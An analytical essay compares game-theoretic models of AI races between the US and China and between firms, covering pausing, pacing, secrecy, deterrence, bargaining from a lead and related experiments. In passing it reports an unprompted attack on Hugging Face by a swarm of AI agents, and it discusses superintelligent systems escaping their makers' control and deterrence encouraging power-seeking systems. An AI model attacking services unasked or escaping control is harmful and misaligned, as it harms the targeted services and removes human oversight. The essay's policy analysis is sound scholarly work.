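In 2013, "Racing to the Precipice" could argue that organisations were effectively ignorant of their own capability because they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. That argument is now dated, since companies constantly test their models against each other's. The more useful comparison is between the last two columns, and its result depends on enmity, μ and the assumption that the highest score always wins.

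### Adding luck

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops that assumption. In its model, two states compete, and a lead in score (again capability minus safety) makes a state more likely to win but doesn't guarantee it. A parameter *m*, called decisiveness, sets how much a lead raises the chance of winning. At *m* = 0, each state wins half the time whatever it does. At *m* = 6, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time, and a state with a lead of 0.5 wins 95% of the time. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the original one.

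More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to bring victory. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut their precautions to win. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, knowing both sides' capabilities is safer than knowing only one's own when decisiveness (*m*) is below 6, and more dangerous above that. They expect decisiveness to be low while nobody knows which approach will work, and high when a new technology is an iteration of an old one. On that reasoning, openness about capabilities would be riskier if powerful AI is a larger version of today's models than if it needs a new idea.

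Two Cold War cases illustrate both effects. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961, when Americans learned the truth, they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. Better information might have slowed that race. Information had the opposite effect in 1957, when the launch of Sputnik showed that the Soviets were slightly ahead. President Eisenhower, who had not made speed a priority, then pushed a delayed satellite project forward. Neither case tests the model, and the first fits it only loosely, since building many missiles is different from building unsafe ones.

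Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser's project is dangerous too, as it would be if both countries ran powerful systems. If both projects contribute equally to the danger, enmity is at its maximum and neither state knows its capability, each chooses half as much safety as it would if only the winner's project were dangerous. A state's precautions then protect it from only half of the danger but slow it down just as much.

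In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han, Pereira and colleagues replaced calculating players with a population of developers who copy whoever is doing well. Unsafe developers work faster than safe ones by a factor *s*, but with probability *p* they suffer a disaster and lose all they have gained. If the final prize is large and near, two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones as long as *s*(1 − *p*) is more than 1. With *s* = 1.5, that holds up to *p* = 33%. But unsafe development keeps spreading up to *p* = 78%, because an unsafe developer beats any safe one it meets. Between 33% and 78%, everyone would be better off if all were safe, yet nearly all become unsafe. Han and colleagues argue that regulation is needed only in this range. Below it, they think rules would do society more harm than good, and above it developers are careful without them. If the prize is distant, the gains from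 each step matter more than the prize, and safe developers do well at lower levels of risk.

In their main model, a disaster harms only the developer who caused it. They report that the results hold when others suffer too. This makes sense because a safe developer racing an unsafe one gets almost nothing anyway, so it has little to lose. Armstrong and colleagues limit the disaster in a similar way, by treating it as no worse than losing the race at full enmity. But a war or a loss of control over AI could destroy things that both countries had before the race began.

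### Does a worse disaster deter?

The obvious guess is that a larger disaster would make both sides more careful. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not. Two states can each deploy AGI or leave it to the other. Let *V* be the value of AGI, π the probability that it is safe, *D* the cost of a disaster to each state, and *I* the cost of deploying. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

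deploying first = π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

following = −(1 − π)*D*

The disaster term is the same in both, so it cancels when a state compares them. Deploying first is better whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

Suppose that *V* is 100, π is 0.8, *D* is 400 and *I* is 10. These numbers, like those in the examples below, are illustrative. The state that deploys first expects 80 − 80 − 10 = −10, and the other expects −80. Both would be better off if neither deployed, but a state that thinks its rival is about to deploy would rather lose 10 than 80. Tan calls the range of *V* in which this happens the "suicide region". Here it runs from 12.5 to 112.5. If *D* doubles to 800, the upper end rises to 212.5, so a worse disaster widens the range in which states deploy at an expected loss.

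The result depends on the assumption, which Tan acknowledges, that if one state waits, the other deploys. He treats the opponent's acceleration as "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred", and contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Their model covers states that have not yet begun to race, and in it mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first.

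Tan's conclusion applies to a race that can no longer be stopped, and it changes if the rival might hold back. Suppose that if one state waits, its rival deploys with probability *q* and otherwise holds back, leaving both at zero. Waiting then loses 80*q* on average, which is better than losing 10 by deploying first if *q* is below 12.5%. If *D* is 800, deploying first loses 90 and waiting loses 160*q* on average, so waiting is better if *q* is below 56%. A worse disaster therefore favours restraint when there is real doubt about whether the rival will deploy.

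A large *D* can still make matters worse if each side thinks it is the more careful. Suppose each state believes that its own AGI would be 80% safe and its rival's only 70% safe. The expected loss from following is then 120 instead of 80, which gives each state a further reason to deploy first. Tan calls the extra 40 the "saviour premium" and cites the heads of several AI companies who justify their part in the race this way. The premium grows with *D*, so greater fear of disaster may make a state hurry more. Washington and Beijing could easily both hold this belief, since each government can see its own precautions better than the other's.

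Tan proposes two remedies. The first would make whoever deploys an unsafe system forfeit money put up in advance. The ideal sum is twice *D*, but Tan admits nobody could pay that much, and no court could impose it on two great powers. The second would promise the loser a share of the prize. In the example where *D* is 400, that share would have to be about 47% to delay deployment until it benefited the two states combined.

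### When a pause pays

Roussel and colleagues also assume that disaster can be worse than losing, but they reach a more hopeful conclusion. In their model, a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that pauses and wins has none. A safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − *W*, and each state loses *C* in a catastrophe. A state that races against a pausing rival is more likely to win, but the parameter σ (sigma) sets how much the outcome also depends on luck.

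For two equally capable states, their formulas give the following thresholds for *C*:

| | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| *W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.91 |

In the first row, both states race if a catastrophe is less than 1.59 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.59 and 8.86, they are in a stag hunt, where each does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Above 8.86, each pauses whatever the other does. Pausing is easier when luck plays a larger role and when the winner's advantage is smaller.

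The catastrophe doesn't cancel out here because pausing makes it less likely. In the first row, a state that pauses while its rival races still has an 18% chance of finishing first, and the result is safe if it does, so pausing cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%. In Tan's model, a state that stands aside doesn't change the danger. The two papers differ on deterrence mainly because they differ on whether one state's restraint can reduce the danger.

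Inequality between the states can also lead one of them to race. Suppose that the stronger state would win 90% of the time if both behaved alike, with *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 and *C* = 2. The stronger state would pause whatever its rival did, but the weaker would race, since its rival's caution gives it a chance to get ahead. If the weaker state feared losing less, with *W* = 0.3, it would pause too. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, similarly find that a state that is behind won't use a risky technology before catching up if the two sides are only moderately hostile.

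In Roussel and colleagues' model, two states that observe a "moratorium" still compete, and one still wins, but safely. This is closer to a slow, careful race than to a ban, and a state that expected to lose such a race might object to both. The 15% figure is rough. It comes from surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a disastrous outcome. If the figure were 5%, the first threshold in the table would rise from 1.59 to 2.93.

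Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments are raising their estimates of *C*. They cite open letters by researchers, polls, the 2023 summit on AI safety in Britain and the safety institutes that followed. But the polls surveyed Americans, and a pause between equals requires both governments to see the danger. Alarm also does not reliably lead to policy, since the American plan *Winning the AI Race* came after the summit and the institutes.

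### Pacing instead of racing

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called on AI developers to "pace the frontier", meaning slow down enough for safety research to catch up. Later that month Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, asked when companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, unlike the four models of states and teams above, each side can change speed at any moment in response to the other.

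In the model, two firms each choose a speed of development between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and a firm's capability is the sum of its past development. The frontier is the capability of whichever firm is ahead. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, advances at a speed *g* between 0 and 1 that neither firm controls. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Once the frontier is above it, a disaster can happen at any time. The rate of disasters, called the hazard, stays the same or rises as the frontier moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

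Until then, a firm's profit grows at a rate α (alpha) for each unit of its own capability and shrinks at a rate β (beta) for each unit of its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms profit when both advance. Development has no direct cost. In the basic model, each firm can see how far the other has advanced.

Suppose that α is 0.10, β is 0.06, *g* is 0.5, and capability is measured in years of full-speed development. If both firms race, their profits grow by 4% a year. If both pace, which means advancing along the safety threshold at speed *g*, their profits grow by 2% a year and there is no danger. Racing therefore adds 2 percentage points of growth, and pacing is at least as good for both if the hazard is 2% a year or more. In general, joint pacing is at least as good as joint racing if

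effective hazard ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β)

The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the true hazard, which may rise. A constant hazard of 2% a year means an 18% chance of disaster within ten years. Firms would accept a slightly lower chance of disaster than that for faster growth, because they count only their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to everyone else.

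Two firms may fail to pace even when pacing is better for both, as the prisoner's dilemma shows. In this model, however, pacing becomes an equilibrium at the same point that it becomes worthwhile. A firm that speeds up gains no lasting lead, because its rival sees this and speeds up too. Both then get the payoff from racing, which is no better than the payoff from pacing. Racing has a separate cutoff, (1 − *g*)α, which is 5% a year in the example.

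| Effective hazard | Is joint racing an equilibrium? | Is joint pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | Yes | No |
| 2% to 5% | Yes | Yes |
| Above 5% | No | Yes |

The cutoffs differ because a firm loses more growth by slowing down alone than by slowing down together with its rival. If both firms slow from racing to pacing, each loses 5 points of growth from its own development but avoids 3 points of damage from its rival's. If only the leading firm slows down, it loses the full 5 points but avoids the danger for as long as it stays ahead. This is worthwhile only if the hazard exceeds 5%.

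The middle range resembles a stag hunt. Suppose the hazard is 4% and both firms discount future profits by 8% a year. Each firm is worth 16.7 times its current annual profit if both pace and 12.5 times if both race. If each expects the other to race, both will race and face a 33% chance of disaster within ten years. Each would be a third better off if both paced.

The firms can also act too late. If the frontier is already above the threshold, they have to stop completely while safety catches up, and they lose growth while remaining in danger. With the same numbers, two equal firms would wait up to 5.8 years for safety to catch up, but would race if it would take longer. Faster safety research shortens the wait and makes racing less tempting. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.75 lowers the two cutoffs to 1% and 2.5%.

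### What secrecy does

Companies work on models internally before they release them, so a rival sees the results late. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag of *L* years between building a capability and deploying it. A firm that secretly races for that long gains an extra lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. With *g* at 0.5 and a lag of one year, the extra lead is half a year of full-speed work. The rival then starts racing too, but it can only match the cheater's speed, so the cheater keeps its lead until the disaster happens.

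Pacing is therefore an equilibrium only if the lag is short enough. In the example, the longest lag that allows it is about 7 months at a hazard of 2.1%, 2.9 years at 2.5% and 16 years at 4%. Above 5%, pacing is an equilibrium at any lag. Secrecy does the most harm when the danger is only just large enough to make pacing worthwhile. These lags are long because the example assumes slow growth. If every annual rate were ten times higher, the limit of 2.9 years would fall to 3.5 months.

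Fudenberg and Koh don't include the rivalry coefficient ψ, but it is easy to add to the example. If capabilities are visible, the lower cutoff stays at 2%, because ψ reduces the payoffs of two equal sides by the same fraction whether they race or pace. If capabilities are hidden, a cheater values both its own gain and its rival's loss. At a hazard of 2.5%, the longest tolerable lag falls from 2.9 years to 1.5 at ψ = 0.25 and to 0.8 at ψ = 0.5. In this model, caring about the gap makes pacing harder mainly when the two sides can't see each other's capabilities clearly.

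Fudenberg and Koh model firms, and mention only in a footnote that they think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Governments would lose more than profits in a disaster, which should make them more willing to pace. But in the formula for profits, a firm that falls behind goes on earning, whereas a government may fear that it would lose its security if it fell behind. The two governments would also have to agree on where the safety threshold lies, and each would have to restrain several companies.

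### Why transparency can help or harm

Openness about capabilities often raises the danger in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, but it helps firms to pace in the model of Fudenberg and Koh. The results differ because Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose their safety level only once. A team that learns its rival is close knows how much safety it has to give up, and there is no later round in which anyone could punish it for doing so. Fudenberg and Koh's firms find out in time to respond when a rival speeds up, which makes speeding up pointless. If the lag never ended, so that firms could not respond, pacing would fail at every hazard below 5% in the example.

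Tan's discussion of inspection includes both effects. If monitoring shows that a rival is years from AGI, a state has time to work on safety. If it shows that the rival is about to finish, the state that is behind may deploy an unsafe system first. The second case is Armstrong and colleagues' close race, at a point where there is no time left to respond. Transparency should therefore help more when the finish line is further away, and more still if, as Babic argues, AI has no finish line. Roussel and colleagues, by contrast, conjecture that states would find a moratorium easier if they were less sure who was ahead, but they have not modelled this.

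From their model, Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams keep their knowledge secret when enmity is high or capability matters a lot, but they add that secrecy can undermine trust and make agreements harder to reach. An outside inspector is a possible compromise. Fudenberg and Koh mention evaluators who work inside AI companies, such as those from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, as a way to reveal progress before deployment. An inspector for two governments could report only whether each was keeping to an agreed limit, without saying how far below it either one was.

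Even that would show each country that the other was level with it if both developed AI right up to the limit. This knowledge would do no harm while the agreement lasted. But if the agreement broke down, they would start the race level, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, two rivals who know they are level take no precautions.

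## Whether a lead or a threat makes agreement easier

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team with a large enough lead can be fully careful. This suggests a case that rivalry makes restraint possible, contrary to the claim that valuing the gap between countries prevents joint action. A country that is ahead has time to work on safety and something to bargain with. A country that fears its rival's AI may threaten to disable it, and such threats may hold both countries back. Without a lead or such threats, a country that slows down may lose.

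### Negotiating from ahead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants AI companies to slow down and the United States to stay ahead. His first reason for slowing down is that AI systems have begun to help build their successors, which speeds up progress. His second is that in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet.

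Under Amodei's plan, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Meanwhile, the United States would protect its lead. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei would restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and act against the theft of models and their unauthorised distillation (training one model on another's answers).

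The argument for negotiating from ahead runs as follows:

1. Safety research takes time, and a country that is ahead can spend part of its lead on it before its rival catches up.
2. Chip controls preserve that lead.
3. A country that expects to stay behind gains from a deal that slows both sides, especially if the leader can otherwise widen the gap.
4. Therefore the United States should keep its lead and its chip controls while it seeks a deal.

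Amodei defended the second premise in a letter of July 2026, writing that China makes too few chips to build better models than the American ones without American hardware (*Anthropic propõe restrição à venda de chips à China*, 2026). Salib's position in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) is closer to the third premise. Salib thinks the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling" to bring China to a mutual deal, but also that China will never accept a deal that makes it permanently second, which is hard to reconcile with the United States keeping its lead.

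The lead may also be too short for the first premise. Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. Yet according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he wrote in his follow-up essay of November 2026 that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If China kept its pace, the United States could gain a year at most before China caught up. Any further time would require a longer lead or slower Chinese progress.

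Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, doubts that the American lead provides much leverage. He told a panel that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to the US government broadcaster VOA. This complicates any talks on cooperation, because a country that expects to overtake its rival has little reason to accept a deal that keeps it behind.

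China's willingness to accept a deal that keeps the United States ahead can depend on how likely it thinks it is to overtake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that being ahead is worth 10 to either country, being behind is worth 4, and racing carries a 20% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. The deal guarantees China 4. If China is sure to stay behind, racing is worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 to it, so it accepts the deal. If it sees a 30% chance of overtaking the United States, racing is worth 0.8 × (0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4) = 4.64, so it refuses. Racing becomes the better choice for China when its chance of overtaking is above about 17%. Chip controls could therefore help bring about a deal if they convince Beijing it is unlikely to catch up.

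Different terms could also make a deal acceptable to both countries. Suppose Washington puts China's chance at only 10%, which makes racing worth 7.52 to the United States. If the two countries could divide the same total of 14 points differently, any deal that gave China between 4.64 and 6.48 would be better for both than racing. In practice, the United States might relax some chip controls in return for limits it could check. McGuire's point is therefore a stronger objection to a deal that preserves the American lead, as Amodei wants, than to deals in general.

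A lead gives even less leverage over a rival that cares about the gap between the two countries. If China's rivalry coefficient ψ is 0.5, a frozen ranking is worth 4 − 5 = −1 to it. Racing with no chance of overtaking is worth −0.8, because a disaster would ruin both countries equally and leave no gap. China would then reject the frozen ranking even if it could never overtake the United States. Bargaining from a lead works best against a rival that cares mainly about its own results, and the claim being tested is that neither the US nor the Chinese government does.

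### The Chinese objection

Chinese critics see Amodei's offer as containment. *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper quoted in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called the offer an attempt to hold back China's AI with technological barriers, preserve American hegemony and exclude China from global AI governance.

The objection in the Chinese state newspaper has some logic, even though such a paper would probably object to any American plan. The chip controls hurt China now, while the benefits of a slower pace would come later and depend on American good faith. The United States could make the same offer even if it wanted only to contain China. To show that containment was not its only aim, it would have to offer something a purely hostile government would not, such as looser controls once China had demonstrably kept to the agreement.

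Negative descriptions of China may also make agreement harder. *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci's letter to *The Straits Times*, argues that Amodei can't expect China to negotiate after calling it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". Falcucci cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat. He acknowledges that the study didn't cover political leaders and that Amodei may be right about both the danger and the controls. He would put more emphasis on what both countries stand to lose, as the Cold War arms talks did.

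Still, the two governments have agreed on some things without settling who leads. In September 2026 they agreed to continue talks on AI and set up an incident channel, although Trump had made clear that he did not want to share the American lead. McGuire thought these limited results might be close to the most the relationship allows. But an incident channel mostly involves coordination, so the agreement provides little evidence about whether a lead would help secure restraint.

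### When a lead provokes the rival

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that the beliefs used to justify racing for a lead also make the race self-defeating. People who favour racing usually believe that superintelligence would let its owner dominate every other state. If so, a rival about to lose the race has a strong reason to go to war first. A system powerful enough to defeat a great power may also escape its makers' control or help a few people seize power at home.

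This is a strong objection to seeking total dominance. It has less force against Amodei's idea of using a lead of some months for safety work, since a lead of that size may not threaten China's survival. But a lead too small to frighten China may also be too small to make it negotiate. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) presses Amodei on which capabilities the United States should lead in, by how much and for how long, and on how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues.

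### Threats that enforce restraint

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a system of deterrence that they call mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy. Its reasoning is roughly this:

1. Each state believes that a rival's superintelligence would threaten its survival.
2. Each can detect a rival's attempt to build one and disable the project before it succeeds.
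3. Each knows that the other would do so.
4. Therefore neither makes the attempt, even if they have no treaty and don't trust each other.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, racing alone brought 4 points and mutual restraint brought 3. If a disabled project is worth nothing, racing alone becomes worse than mutual restraint once sabotage is more than 25% likely to succeed. A threat can therefore deter without being certain to work. Rivalry may strengthen the threat, because a state that gains satisfaction from its rival's losses will accept more harm to itself to inflict them, which makes its threat easier to believe. In this case, concern about the gap between the two states supports restraint, contrary to the claim.

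Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude in *Against racing to AGI* that the proposal could buy time but probably not much more. Progress in AI comes partly from better algorithms and chips, and disabling one large project would not stop those improvements. As methods improve, developers may no longer need the huge data centres that make a project easy to find.

They also worry about war. If states protect their projects well enough to resist sabotage, military attack would be the only threat left. One government might then attack because it wrongly believed that the other was secretly training a forbidden system. Deterrence also works only if all the important decision-makers already believe in it. A government that doesn't think its rival fears superintelligence won't expect an attack, and may go ahead with its project. Nuclear deterrence has the same weakness, but nuclear weapons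 change more slowly than AI.

It is also unclear whether deterrence would make AI safer. Two hostile states would want systems that favour their own side and can defeat a powerful enemy, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear that this could encourage systems to seek power. But deterrence would leave more time for safety research, and a race would also increase the risk of war. They can't say which risk is greater, so they leave open whether states should try deterrence. They suggest it could give negotiators time to reach an agreement, though too much hostility would prevent one.

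Deterrence is also hard to combine with Amodei's plan. He wants the United States to stay ahead, but a working system of mutual sabotage would keep either country from getting too far ahead. A government that relied on both approaches would need a lead large enough to bargain with but small enough not to provoke a Chinese attack.

Threats could instead support an agreement after it exists. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the consultancy Gladstone AI, expect fear of AI, more than fear of each other, to bring the two presidents together. Jeremie Harris told Shapira, in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that he expects an AI incident with a death toll, after which Trump would meet Xi and insist that China stop. He thinks a treaty has no chance because the Senate would have to ratify it. The brothers want the United States to prepare ways of enforcing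 a less formal deal before such an incident. On their account, a lead doesn't bring about the agreement, though the means of enforcement might make both sides keep it.

### A rival that keeps going

The most common argument against slowing down concerns one-sided restraint:

1. If the United States slowed down alone, China would keep going.
2. China would then take the lead.
3. A Chinese lead would be worse for the United States than the dangers of moving fast.
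4. Therefore the United States should not slow down alone.

Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, cites a Reuters report in which Trump opposed a slowdown on these grounds, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Leavy (2026) agreed with him in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Even if the argument is sound, it only rules out restraint without an agreement, and it could equally be a reason to negotiate one.

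Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply with four payoff tables. They start with the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing seem to have in mind, then change one payoff at a time. The table below gives one country's payoffs, and the other's are the same. The last column, which is not in their paper, shows how confident a country must be that its rival will hold back before holding back is at least as good as racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the payoffs beyond their order, so the percentages are only illustrations.

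| Assumption added | Both restrain | Race alone | Restrain alone | Both race | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the case for racing) | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | No level is enough |
| A joint race is more dangerous than advocates think | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | No level is enough |
| Racing alone may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Cooperation and deterrence make restraint safer | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 33% |

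Even if a joint race becomes more dangerous, each country still does better by racing, whatever the other does. Doubts about whether racing alone would bring dominance then reduce its payoff from 4 to 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy, which is correct if "dominant" means strictly better in every case. But racing is still as good as restraint if the rival holds back and better if the rival races, so a country with any doubt about its rival would race.

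Only the final change produces a stag hunt, by raising the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5. This is the weakest step, because it counts the benefits of successful cooperation in an argument about whether cooperation can succeed. If those benefits added only 1 point, a country would need to be 50% confident of the other's restraint, instead of 33%, to choose restraint itself.

Their second table makes a joint race more dangerous but leaves the payoff for racing alone at 4, although they argue that AI endangers the winner too. If that danger reduced the payoff to 2, the second table would already be a stag hunt, with a threshold of 50%. *The Manhattan Trap* is most useful to their case here because it concentrates on the danger to the winner. They also leave open the possibility that a disaster would be much worse than losing to a rival. If it made mutual racing worth less than 0, restraint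 would be the better reply even to a rival certain to race.

The premise that China would keep going regardless is also uncertain. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that no race to AGI had yet begun, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were open-weight, so anyone could download and run them. They cited Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no good public evidence that China was pursuing such a race. Both judgements came before the rapid progress of 2026, and McGuire's remark that China believes it can catch up suggests they may no longer hold.

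If the United States slowed its AI development, China's progress might slow too, even if China kept trying to advance. Several groups have described how the United States could pace its development, including the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026). ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them. Following closely lets Chinese companies learn from American models, copy methods that already work and pick up ideas.

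If American companies delayed new models by six months for extra tests, Chinese companies would go about six months without new models to learn from, so the gap might stay the same or even grow. Limits on computing power would shrink the American lead more, but ChinaTalk doubts they would eliminate it. Each step up in capability requires several times as much computing power as the one before. If a step required ten times as much, a company that gave up half its computing power would fall behind by only about 0.3 of a step.

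These estimates weaken the second premise, that China would take the lead. They are less helpful on safety, because holding back a finished model does little about the danger inside the company, where capabilities would keep rising. This measure best preserves the lead but does the least to slow development. ChinaTalk also concludes that the United States could regulate its companies without an agreement with China. If that is right, one-sided restraint is safer than its critics think, which also makes an agreement less necessary than its advocates think.

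### The facts in dispute

The disagreement depends partly on how long a lead lasts. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that dominance may require being far ahead of the rival, not just being first to reach some level of capability. A large lead would be hard to keep if the follower could steal or distil the leader's models. A short lead would give Washington little leverage, but it would also make falling behind less frightening, since the United States could catch up too. If instead an AI improved itself so quickly that a few months' lead became an enormous one, the lead would be much more valuable, but the leader would also be most likely to lose control of the technology at that point.

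Verification matters to all sides because, without it, a secret project could break an agreement, and a false alarm could lead to an attack under a system of deterrence. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei wants any agreement with authoritarian governments to address secret non-compliance. Jeremie Harris says that the technology to confirm a Chinese halt with confidence doesn't yet exist. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more hopeful, because the most advanced systems may still need large computing centres, which are fairly easy to monitor. But they note that more efficient methods could make secret projects easier to hide, and that inspectors might learn secrets unrelated to the agreement.

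Amodei's embedded evaluators would be an early test of how much access companies will tolerate. Zvi Mowshowitz's December 2026 commentary, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the same full access as employees, partly to protect intellectual property. Companies that hesitate to open their systems to evaluators they chose themselves will presumably resist inspectors acting for China even more.

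Finally, China has to believe that the United States would stop if China did. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might reach powerful AI first. That objection would not apply if everyone paused, so Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included all the relevant parties. China has reason to ask American leaders the same question, because it would gain nothing by stopping if they continued anyway. Trump's remark about winning AI gives it little reason to think they would stop.

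American actions could give Beijing some evidence of restraint. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Six weeks is 23% of a six-month lead, or 12% of a 12-month lead. Anthropic also waits 14 days before letting any new model that advances the frontier work on future models, except on safety. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Such a law would be better evidence for Beijing than one company's promise, because it would also bind Anthropic's American competitors and Congress could repeal it only in public.

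## Experiments with people, language models and simulation games

The disputes over leads, threats and pauses depend partly on how people behave when a rival may overtake them. Experiments can provide evidence on this because researchers can fix the payoffs and change one thing at a time. To test whether caring about the gap with a rival prevents cooperation, researchers could have two groups play the same game and show only one group their rival's score or their own rank. If that group cooperated less, comparison with the rival would be the likely cause. The AI race experiments below examine related obstacles, such as distrust and the temptation of a large prize, but don't include this test.

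### Settling for the worse equilibrium

Economists study distrust in groups with the weakest-link game, a stag hunt for many players that resembles a production line moving at the speed of its slowest worker. Suppose each player chooses an effort from 1 to 7 and earns twice the lowest effort in the group minus their own effort. Each player earns 7 if everyone chooses 7 and 1 if everyone chooses 1, but a player who chooses 7 while someone else chooses 1 loses 5. Any level of effort is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, and all players prefer the equilibrium where everyone chooses 7.

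Yet groups in games of this kind tend to fall quickly to the lowest effort, as van Huyck, Battalio and Beil found in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). This is the worst equilibrium, but also the only choice that is safe whatever the others do. Similarly, in early experiments with two-person stag hunts, when players couldn't talk, most chose the hare if it was risk-dominant, meaning it paid better against someone equally likely to choose either option.

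In the stag hunt used earlier to study rivalry, racing is risk-dominant because restraint required 67% confidence that the rival would also hold back, even at ψ = 0. Two strangers might therefore race even if neither cared about the gap. However, later experiments gave mixed results, and some economists now think such failures to coordinate are the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it.

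The number of players also matters. If each player is 90% likely to make the full effort, a player with one partner can be 90% confident that the partner will do so, but a player with 13 partners can be only 25% confident that all of them will. A pause agreed by two governments looks like the two-player case, but it becomes the 14-player case if it depends on seven companies in each country acting independently. Governments do have an advantage over the players in these experiments because they can talk to each other.

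Competition between groups can improve coordination within them. In one version of the weakest-link game, two groups competed, and only the group with the higher minimum effort earned anything. Players in this version worked together better than members of a single group playing alone. Groups also did better when everyone earned the usual payoffs and the winning group received a bonus. By analogy, rivalry with China could help American companies and agencies work with one another. These results do not show how rivalry affects cooperation between the two countries, because the competing groups had no joint task.

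### A race between two people

Han, whose earlier model had developers copying whoever was doing well, has also studied how people behave in a race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each participant played a company competing with one anonymous rival for "technological supremacy". The rules were:

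- In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which advanced them 1 step, and unsafe development, which advanced them 1.5 steps.
- A round paid 1 point each if both were safe and 2 points each if both were unsafe. If they differed, the unsafe player got 2.4 and the safe player 0.6.
- The race lasted at least five rounds. It then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so the average length was nine rounds.
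- The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2. Players who tied got 50 points each.
- A winner, or a player who tied, could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

Recklessness could therefore ruin only the player who was reckless, and only if that player won. The experiment doesn't test how people behave when a disaster would hurt both sides, which is the situation that most concerns the United States and China. A player would then have to fear the rival's recklessness as well as its own. Tan disagrees with Roussel and colleagues about whether that fear leads to restraint, and this experiment can't settle the question.

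The table below shows average earnings in points, calculated from the rules, for players who make the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Both unsafe | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 |

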